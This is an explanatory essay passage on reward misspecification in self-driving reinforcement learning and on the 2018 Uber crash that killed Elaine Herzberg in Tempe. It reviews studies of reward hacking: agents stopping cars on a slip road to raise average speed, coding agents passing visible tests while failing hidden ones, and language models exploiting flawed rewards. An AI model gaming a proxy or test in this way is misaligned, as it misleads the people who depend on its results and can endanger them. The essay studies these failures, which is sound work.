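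There is a safe way to shape rewards. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that designers can give every situation s a "potential" Φ(s), which is higher the more promising the situation looks, and pay the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. If γ is 1 and the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, the bonuses over a whole trip add up to −Φ(start), whatever the car does. They can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A car that drives in circles gains no bonus overall, because it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in.

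None of the eight in-depth papers that used shaping separated the extra rewards from the real ones, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those, the racing paper, reported that its cars missed the best line through the track because they always tried to stay in the middle, which the formula had rewarded them for doing.

### Reward functions in 2026

Driving rewards published in 2026 are better in some respects, but the penalty for a crash is still very low. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated taxi that responds to requests such as "drive faster". In its fast mode, the car earns up to 3 points a second for driving at the speed limit. It loses 10 for stopping without a reason and 50 for a collision. The researchers wanted collision avoidance to dominate every other objective, but 17 seconds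 at the speed limit make up for a collision. They chose these values through "empirical fine-tuning".

On a one-minute trip at the speed limit, finishing earns 180 points and crashing halfway earns 40. Staying parked loses 600 points if the stopping penalty applies every second. These totals omit the terms for keeping a sensible distance from the vehicle ahead, which would not change the ranking. Crashing would score higher than parking even without the stopping penalty.

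In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars that they hope to eventually run on real streets in Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, spaced about five seconds apart, and with the settings they used for testing, it loses 1 + 0.1v points for a collision at v metres per second. At 50 km/h, eight waypoints earn 2 points and a collision loses 2.39. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores −1.39, which is worse than the 0 it would get for parking. But driving still scores higher than parking on average unless the car crashes this way on more than about 59% of its trips.

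The table shows these two formulas alongside three of the older ones. Each formula has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Reward function | Finish | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Distance per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | None: the crash beats parking |
| Road junctions (2018) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 1.02 km |
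| Braoui and colleagues (2026) | 180 | −600 | 40 | None: the crash beats parking |
| Sisask and colleagues (2026) | 2 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.66 km |

(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix to the 2021 review prints a crash score of −516, which omits the effect of speed. Its final figure of 1.02 km matches the score in the table.)

The trained cars crash much less often than these distances might suggest. The taxi had no collisions in 25 test runs. Gigaflow, an earlier system with similar rewards to the Tartu cars, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to Sisask and colleagues. In ordinary traffic, avoiding a crash usually delays the car by a few seconds, and even a small crash penalty outweighs that delay. The size of the penalty matters most when the only safe choice is to abandon the trip, for instance in thick fog.

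In the Tartu experiment, Sisask and colleagues also varied the penalty for collisions, giving each simulated driver its own collision weight, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Drivers with weights below 0.1 made up a tenth of the total but were involved in 49% of collisions. If the weight had made no difference, they would have been involved in about 19%. Raising the weight above 0.25, however, did not further reduce how often drivers hit the edge of the road.

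Their formula also has no reward for giving way to pedestrians. When the researchers placed someone waiting at the side of a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the person was already walking across, the car drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of tests.

Other designs from 2026 deal with some of these faults. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) doubles a vehicle's collision penalty if it hits a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the doubled penalty is between 6.8 and 10.8 points, while reaching a goal earns 1 point. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives 1 point for a goal, and its penalty for any collision at that speed is between 1.4 and 4.4 points. *Beyond Policy Support* gives the usual points for progress only for stretches of driving without a crash. Researchers also seem more willing to print their numbers in full, although a handful of papers is too few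 to show how common that is.

The clearest example of a point value for hitting a pedestrian comes from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026). A simulated car shares the streets with 12 pedestrians, some of whom jaywalk. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses 50 for hitting someone, so one arrival cancels out one person hit. It also earns points for progress but none for stopping, because the researchers didn't want it to give way forever. After training, it reached its destination in 78% of runs and hit a pedestrian in 14%. Arrivals and collisions alone give it an average of 32 points a run, while a parked car would get none. The researchers don't present this as safe driving, and say a real car would need separate safety layers.

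## Why can a more capable agent do worse by the same goal?

Training is a search for policies that score highly, so the car's final behaviour depends on both the reward function and which policies the search can reach. A more capable agent can reach more policies because it has a larger neural network, more practice, better sensors or finer control. If the reward function contains an error, some of these extra policies may score highly by exploiting it.

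Suppose a car's designers can't measure danger directly, so they count hard braking instead. The car earns 1 point for each km/h of average speed and loses 5 points each time it brakes hard. In the table, "true value" is the value the designers would give a trip, where an ordinary safe trip is worth 10.

| Policy | Average speed | Hard brakes per trip | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
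| Parked: never set off | 0 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: crawl, and brake hard at shadows | 20 km/h | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Careful: slow down early near parked vans | 32 km/h | 0.4 | 30 | 10 |
| Reckless: never brake hard for anyone | 40 km/h | 0 | 40 | −88 |

The reckless policy is worth 12 on most trips because the passenger arrives sooner. But on one trip in 1,000 the car hits someone, which the designers value at −100,000, so the policy's average value is about −88 per trip.

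An agent with a weak search that finds only the parked, timid and careful policies will choose the careful one. An agent with a wider search also finds the reckless policy and chooses it, because it scores 10 points more than the careful one. Both agents have the same reward function. Testing that function on the three harmless policies would not have exposed the error, since it ranks them as the designers would.

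### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, as usually stated, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

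Hard braking is a useful measure of danger among human drivers because those who rarely brake hard have mostly avoided dangerous situations. A driver can also avoid hard braking by not braking when somebody steps into the road. Hardly any human would do that, so the measure still works for human drivers, but a search for behavior that scores well on it would not exclude that option.

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify which measures will fail or how badly. Researchers have since proved more exact results.

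### When can a higher score never do harm?

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers the expected total of the other. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the two expected totals, there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two functions are *unhackable*, and a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true value. In the driving table, the proxy and the true value are hackable, but they would be unhackable without the reckless policy.

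A small change to a proxy goal can make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is safe, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter.

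The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness in the choice. Allowing *stochastic* policies, which make some choices at random, creates many more opportunities for reversals. Suppose the car tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive carefully or stay parked. On average, this policy scores 15 and has a true value of 5, while the timid policy scores 10 and has a true value of 6. Replacing the timid policy with the coin toss therefore raises the score but lowers the true value, even without the reckless policy.

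This happens because the timid policy is a third of the way from parked to careful on the proxy, but six tenths of the way on the true value. Any coin that comes up "drive" with a probability between those two fractions therefore scores higher than the timid policy on the proxy but lower on the true value. To prevent such reversals, every policy would have to sit at the same fraction on both scales, which would make the proxy the true reward in different units.

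Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that randomise at every moment instead of once per trip. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some useful, imperfect proxy is always unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies differ along only a single line in how often they take each action in each situation. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists.

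The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the coin toss, which lowers the true value by one point, the same as the reckless policy, which kills people. It also counts policies that training would almost certainly never find. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy *could* lead to a worse policy, but it doesn't show whether training will find one or how much harm that policy would do.

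### What the reward function leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a more alarming conclusion. In its model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. The agent keeps raising its proxy score until it can't raise it any further.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that neither can fall below zero:

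| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of the other two, so the true value rises. Later, the losses outweigh the gains, but the proxy still rewards the trade. The designers would have done best to stop the system midway, but they couldn't have known this from the proxy score.

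A car's speed similarly trades off against the space and time it leaves for pedestrians. A beginner can improve both, for example by learning to stay on the road. Once it drives competently, much of any further gain in speed comes from leaving pedestrians less space and time, and a reward function that doesn't mention pedestrians doesn't penalize this.

The general theorem covers any fixed proxy that omits at least one thing people care about. Fully optimising such a proxy leaves true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or very undesirable, which is typical where there are diminishing returns. Second, something the proxy omits must be able to get bad enough to bring true value that low, so the damage is limited if its worst possible level is mild. The model also assumes that the agent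 pushes the proxy to its limit, whereas real training usually stops earlier.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent could leave unchanged everything the proxy doesn't mention, or people could keep updating the proxy as circumstances change. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. But a car can't leave everything else unchanged, because just driving down a street changes it, and updating the proxy works only if people notice the damage in time and can still change it.

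A small error in the reward can make an agent perform badly, even if the reward omits nothing. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent that earns a large reward at a destination but must pass through an unpleasant halfway point. Say the destination is worth 20 points, the halfway point is worth −1, and each journey takes about 1,000 steps. The best policy then averages about 0.019 points a step. If the designers give 1 point for being at the halfway point, because it leads somewhere good, the agent can earn 1 point a step by staying there. Its true average is then −1, the worst any policy can get. Van Roy built the example to be extreme, but he also cites a game-playing agent that got stuck at the top of a ladder it needed to climb to reach a key. People had compared short clips of play, and the reward learned from their choices assigned value to the top of the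 ladder in itself.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how capability affects such errors. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic in which the agent sets social distancing rules, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. They grouped the flaws into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in the pedestrian example.

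| Kind of flaw | Traffic example | Pedestrian version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Travel time and acceleration both count, but acceleration counts too little | Hitting someone loses 50 points and arriving earns 50 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed stands in for travel time | Hard braking stands in for danger |
| Too narrow a scope | A city monitors only its highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Only people at marked crossings count |

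Scope can be too narrow in time as well as space. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a standard score that checks a car's planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 28 metres between those checks, and the path can drift over that distance without losing points. The researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds for training.

In the best-known of Pan and colleagues' experiments, cars on a slip road had to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controlled some of the merging cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The true goal was to keep travel times short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

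Simple arithmetic explains why stopping scores better. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the slip road. If they merge and everyone drives at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50. If the two cars wait and the others drive at 60, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 60 + 2 \times 0}{22} \approx 54.5$$

The proxy goes up, while the passengers in the two stopped cars get nowhere.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted these sudden drops. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. Each of their three detectors did worse than guessing, or only a little better, on at least one task.

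Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

This can happen even when the proxy is related to the real goal. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, and the merging task was the only one tested with a negative correlation. A correlation describes only the policies someone has already looked at, as with the three harmless policies in the driving table.

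In four of the nine cases, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew. It fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope, but nine cases are too few for a general rule. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the diabetes task, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as worse because they had defined the true goal as keeping costs down. In the pandemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular. Many people would prefer the larger network in both of these tasks, but it is hard to say the same of the case where cars were stuck on a slip road.

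### Does the pattern hold in newer work?

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained new agents on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks. Maximising average speed again led the automated cars to block the slip road. They then repaired each reward function using a simulated person's choices between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's. Training for longer on the repaired functions did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the diabetes task it eventually worsened the results, probably because the repair had left an error that the agent could find only with longer training.

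In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in driving software they were adapting to a new vehicle. They trained it first to imitate human drivers, then to raise a standard score for planned paths. They tested it on four-second simulated events.

| Training | Score for planned paths | Successful events | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
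| Imitation, then the planned-path score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then a corrected reward | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The score is based on a whole planned path, but the car follows only the first half-second or so before making a new plan. The trained software began each plan about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was already going. An error like this barely affected the score, which changed by less than 0.001 when the researchers made the start of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster. But on the road, the car repeated the error with every new plan. The corrected reward was based on the driving that resulted from following a series of plans, and it also favoured changes of speed within the range of human drivers.

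The researchers tested only 90 events and chose many of them because the original software was likely to fail there. When they repeated the experiment on a public benchmark, training on the planned-path score reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. This kind of flaw can therefore do serious damage on one set of roads without doing any on another.

With a better reward, more training can help a great deal. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward functions in the CARLA simulator. One was a popular formula that gave separate points for speed, position and direction. The other rewarded only progress along the route, reduced that reward for minor violations, and ended the drive after a collision. When each training update used four times as much driving, the driving score under the popular formula fell from 34 to 2, because on many routes the car just collected the points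 it could get without moving. Under the simpler formula, the score rose from 21 to 38.

Cars trained on the popular formula sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because they earned points for standing still at a red light and could earn more by staying for the next one. This is a clearer example of Goodhart's law than the formula's collapse, which doesn't quite fit because the car was doing badly by the formula too. With more training, many of the cars stopped waiting at green lights, though they still approached them slowly. Jaeger and colleagues raised the score from 31 to 64 using the simpler reward and 30 times as much driving. The resulting car had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01 on the benchmark, compared with 0.45 for the earlier system that introduced the popular formula.

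### Do capable systems understand the goal better?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the risk of these problems rises directly with capability. There is also a reasonable argument that capability should reduce them, because a more capable AI system should be better at working out what its designers meant. Similarly, a person who knows a city well needs fewer instructions to drive a taxi there, because they can work out what the passenger wants.

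Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, provide some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. They gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written description and a set of visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at inferring the intent behind the description.

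The results may also reflect a difference in skill. A weak model may understand that the features must work together but be unable to build them that way. The gap would then shrink as models became more skilled, even if they understood the goal no better. No model closed the gap completely, and giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably reduce it. In several settings, the worst cases got worse.

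Other studies of language models have found mixed results. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones exploited flawed rewards less often. But a reward that judged only the outcome pushed even the largest model in the wrong direction. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one test environment, visible exploitation appeared only once models were large enough, much like the sudden changes in the traffic simulation.

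Comparisons between models of different sizes are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in training too. For that reason, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about size. It cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a version of it with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. If that difference is typical, how strongly training optimizes for a flawed reward may matter more than the model's size.

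Understanding what people want also helps only if it affects what the agent does. A language model that receives an instruction in English can use its knowledge of people to interpret it. A driving policy trained on the speed-and-braking formula receives only a score, never the sentence "do not kill pedestrians". If the careful policy got better at predicting when people will step out, it could drive faster and brake hard less often, and it might score more than the reckless policy's 40 points. But at any given speed, a car that will brake hard for a pedestrian can never score more than one that won't.

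## How did a car that had detected a pedestrian for 5.6 seconds still hit her?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49 and pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that drive a car without a human at the controls. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software didn't generate a plan to slow down until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

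The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the data that the car had recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software registered and decided at each moment. The car mostly followed rules that Uber's engineers had written. Nothing in the report suggests that the car was exploiting a flawed score, like the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points.

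### The last six seconds

The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second), just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
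| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
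| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly by then, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The plan to steer around her would have moved the car to the right, the direction she was walking.

### Why the software kept losing her path

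Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its *tracking history*, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it, and its *goal*, the typical aim of an object with that label. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

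Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history. This matters because calculating a speed takes at least two positions:

$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Suppose a woman is 8 metres to the left of a car's path and a second later she is 6.5 metres from it. She is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in a little over 4 seconds. If the software deletes the first position, it can't work this out. Each new label therefore turned Herzberg into an object that had only just appeared, with no known movement. (A Cruise robotaxi also dropped its tracking of a pedestrian 2 seconds before hitting her in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).)

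Lost history doesn't fully explain the failure. The "bicycle" label lasted for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the software had time to build up a new history. It still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, when she was walking across it. The published data don't show how heavily the software weighed her observed movement against the goal that came with the label. But the result resembles Pan and colleagues' "wrong concept" errors, because the software seems to have relied on how bicycles usually behave instead of how this person was behaving.

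The software would have planned around any object that it predicted would be in the car's path, including a bicycle or an unknown object. The wrong labels were dangerous because they led it to predict that she would be somewhere else.

### Could the car recognise people away from crosswalks?

Many accounts of the crash, including IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, say that the system couldn't classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The claim probably comes from a sentence in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* that Fortune (2019) and others quoted: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

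According to the same NTSB document, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict their paths from their observed speed and direction as long as it kept detecting them as pedestrians. The NTSB's final report also says that the software could identify pedestrians and might have predicted a crossing in the middle of a block. If it had kept classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might therefore have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

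The NTSB's own wording makes the confusion understandable. In one passage, it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian *because* she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither passage explains why the software classified her as "bicycle" or "other" instead.

The software had no built-in assumption that people cross roads between crosswalks. Uber must have known that they do. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Beside the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs directing people to use the crosswalk.

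### Why the car did not brake

The car had plenty of room to stop when Herzberg entered the lane next to it. It was then 3.9 seconds and 74 metres from the point of impact. At 20 metres per second, with Uber's maximum automatic braking of 7 metres per second squared, an idealised car needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ m}$$

Uber also limited *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that limit, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and its stopping distance rises to about 42 metres. The car could still have stopped within Uber's limits if it had started braking 2.2 seconds before the impact, but the late prediction turned the situation into an emergency.

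The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take harder braking, or a faster build-up, than those limits allowed. Uber had given it two special rules for emergencies:

- **Wait one second.** The software held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this *action suppression*. Contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account, the operator received no alert when the second began.
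- **Brake hard only if that would prevent the collision.** If the hazard was still there after a second and braking within the limits could avoid it, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Together, these rules almost always prevented hard braking unless the hazard moved away or had been a false alarm. By definition, an emergency already needed more braking than the software could use. After another second at nearly full speed, the car would be much closer and would need even more.

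In Tempe, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began, and it used up about 19 of them before the wait ended. If it had instead braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, its speed at the point of impact would have been

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s} \approx 17 \text{ mph}$$

An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the braking builds up, as the following estimates show. They all assume the car responds as soon as the software recognises the emergency.

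| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the average that police found the car could reach there | Stops about a metre and a half short |

Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the last two rows of the table are too optimistic. (The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes an estimate of 24 mph after 1.3 seconds of braking, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it would have had more than 1.3 seconds to slow down.) But the table also leaves out the extra time that a slower car gives the pedestrian to get clear. Braking at once at 7 metres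 per second squared would have delayed the car by over 0.4 seconds, long enough for someone walking briskly to cover more than half a metre.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which worked by different rules, but Uber had modified the car to switch this system off whenever the automated driving system was on. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing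 a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber had the car wait one second because its experimental software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous too. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), Uber wanted "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking, but the crashes show that Uber's concern was plausible.

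A simple calculation shows what the designers had to weigh. Let *p* be the probability that a detected hazard is real, *M* the harm that immediate braking would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm done by braking hard for nothing. The operator may save the situation anyway, so let *q* be the probability that she doesn't. Immediate braking is then worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,M > (1-p)\,F$$

Suppose *M* is 1,000 times as large as *F*. With no operator, *q* is 1, and the car should brake if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the hazard is real. If the operator catches 99 out of 100 real hazards, the threshold rises to about 9%, and waiting looks much more reasonable. If she misses one in three, the threshold is only 0.3%. Whether the car was right to wait therefore depended heavily on how well the operator was watching the road.

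*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) describes the crash as a conflict between accuracy and speed, in which the car failed to resolve contradictory sensor information in time to brake. That fits the one-second wait quite well but the preceding seconds less well, because the car only needed to register that something was moving across the road towards its lane to slow down for Herzberg. It didn't need to classify her as a pedestrian or a cyclist first.

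The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Concern about false alarms is also a weaker reason for not braking at that point, because the software had already spent a second checking that the hazard was real.

### The operator and the company

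The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to keep her hands over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

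The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of protection against *automation complacency*, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

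Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. So as Uber's software improved, its operators were likely to become less dependable in the emergencies that the software left to them. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team but relied on the company's general "norms", such as "We make bold bets", instead of a formal safety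 plan. The division also had no manager for operational safety.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of both the driving system and the operator, Vasquez, "symptoms of a deeper problem", IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems. But Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

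### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| An object's label changes | Discard its earlier positions | Keep them |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No explicit goal | May have the goal of crossing |
| Emergency detected | Hold back braking for one second | No delay |
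| Collision looks unavoidable | Sound an alert and slow gradually | Brake to reduce the impact |
| Limit on braking build-up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |

Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority.

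Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash that its engineers already knew in detail. The software also contained other improvements, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

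Uber said that removing the one-second wait had not increased false alarms. That suggests the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards was less severe than the original rule implied. But by then the cars were running newer software and travelling at no more than 25 mph, so the result might not hold at 45 mph.

### How much of the crash does the specification explain?

The software failed to recognise Herzberg mainly because it lacked the ability, and even a perfectly worded rule about pedestrians would not have corrected that. The specification explains most of what the software did next. Uber's engineers knew that labels would sometimes be wrong or missing, and they designed how the software treated such objects. They could have had it keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and slow the car for anything moving towards its lane.

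The braking rule is the clearest departure from the intended goal. Once the car couldn't avoid a collision within its limits, the rule treated an impact at 39 mph the same as one at 17 mph, though hardly anyone who wanted a car not to kill pedestrians would consider the two equally bad. The PDMS driving score has the same gap, because any at-fault collision reduces it to zero, whatever the speed.

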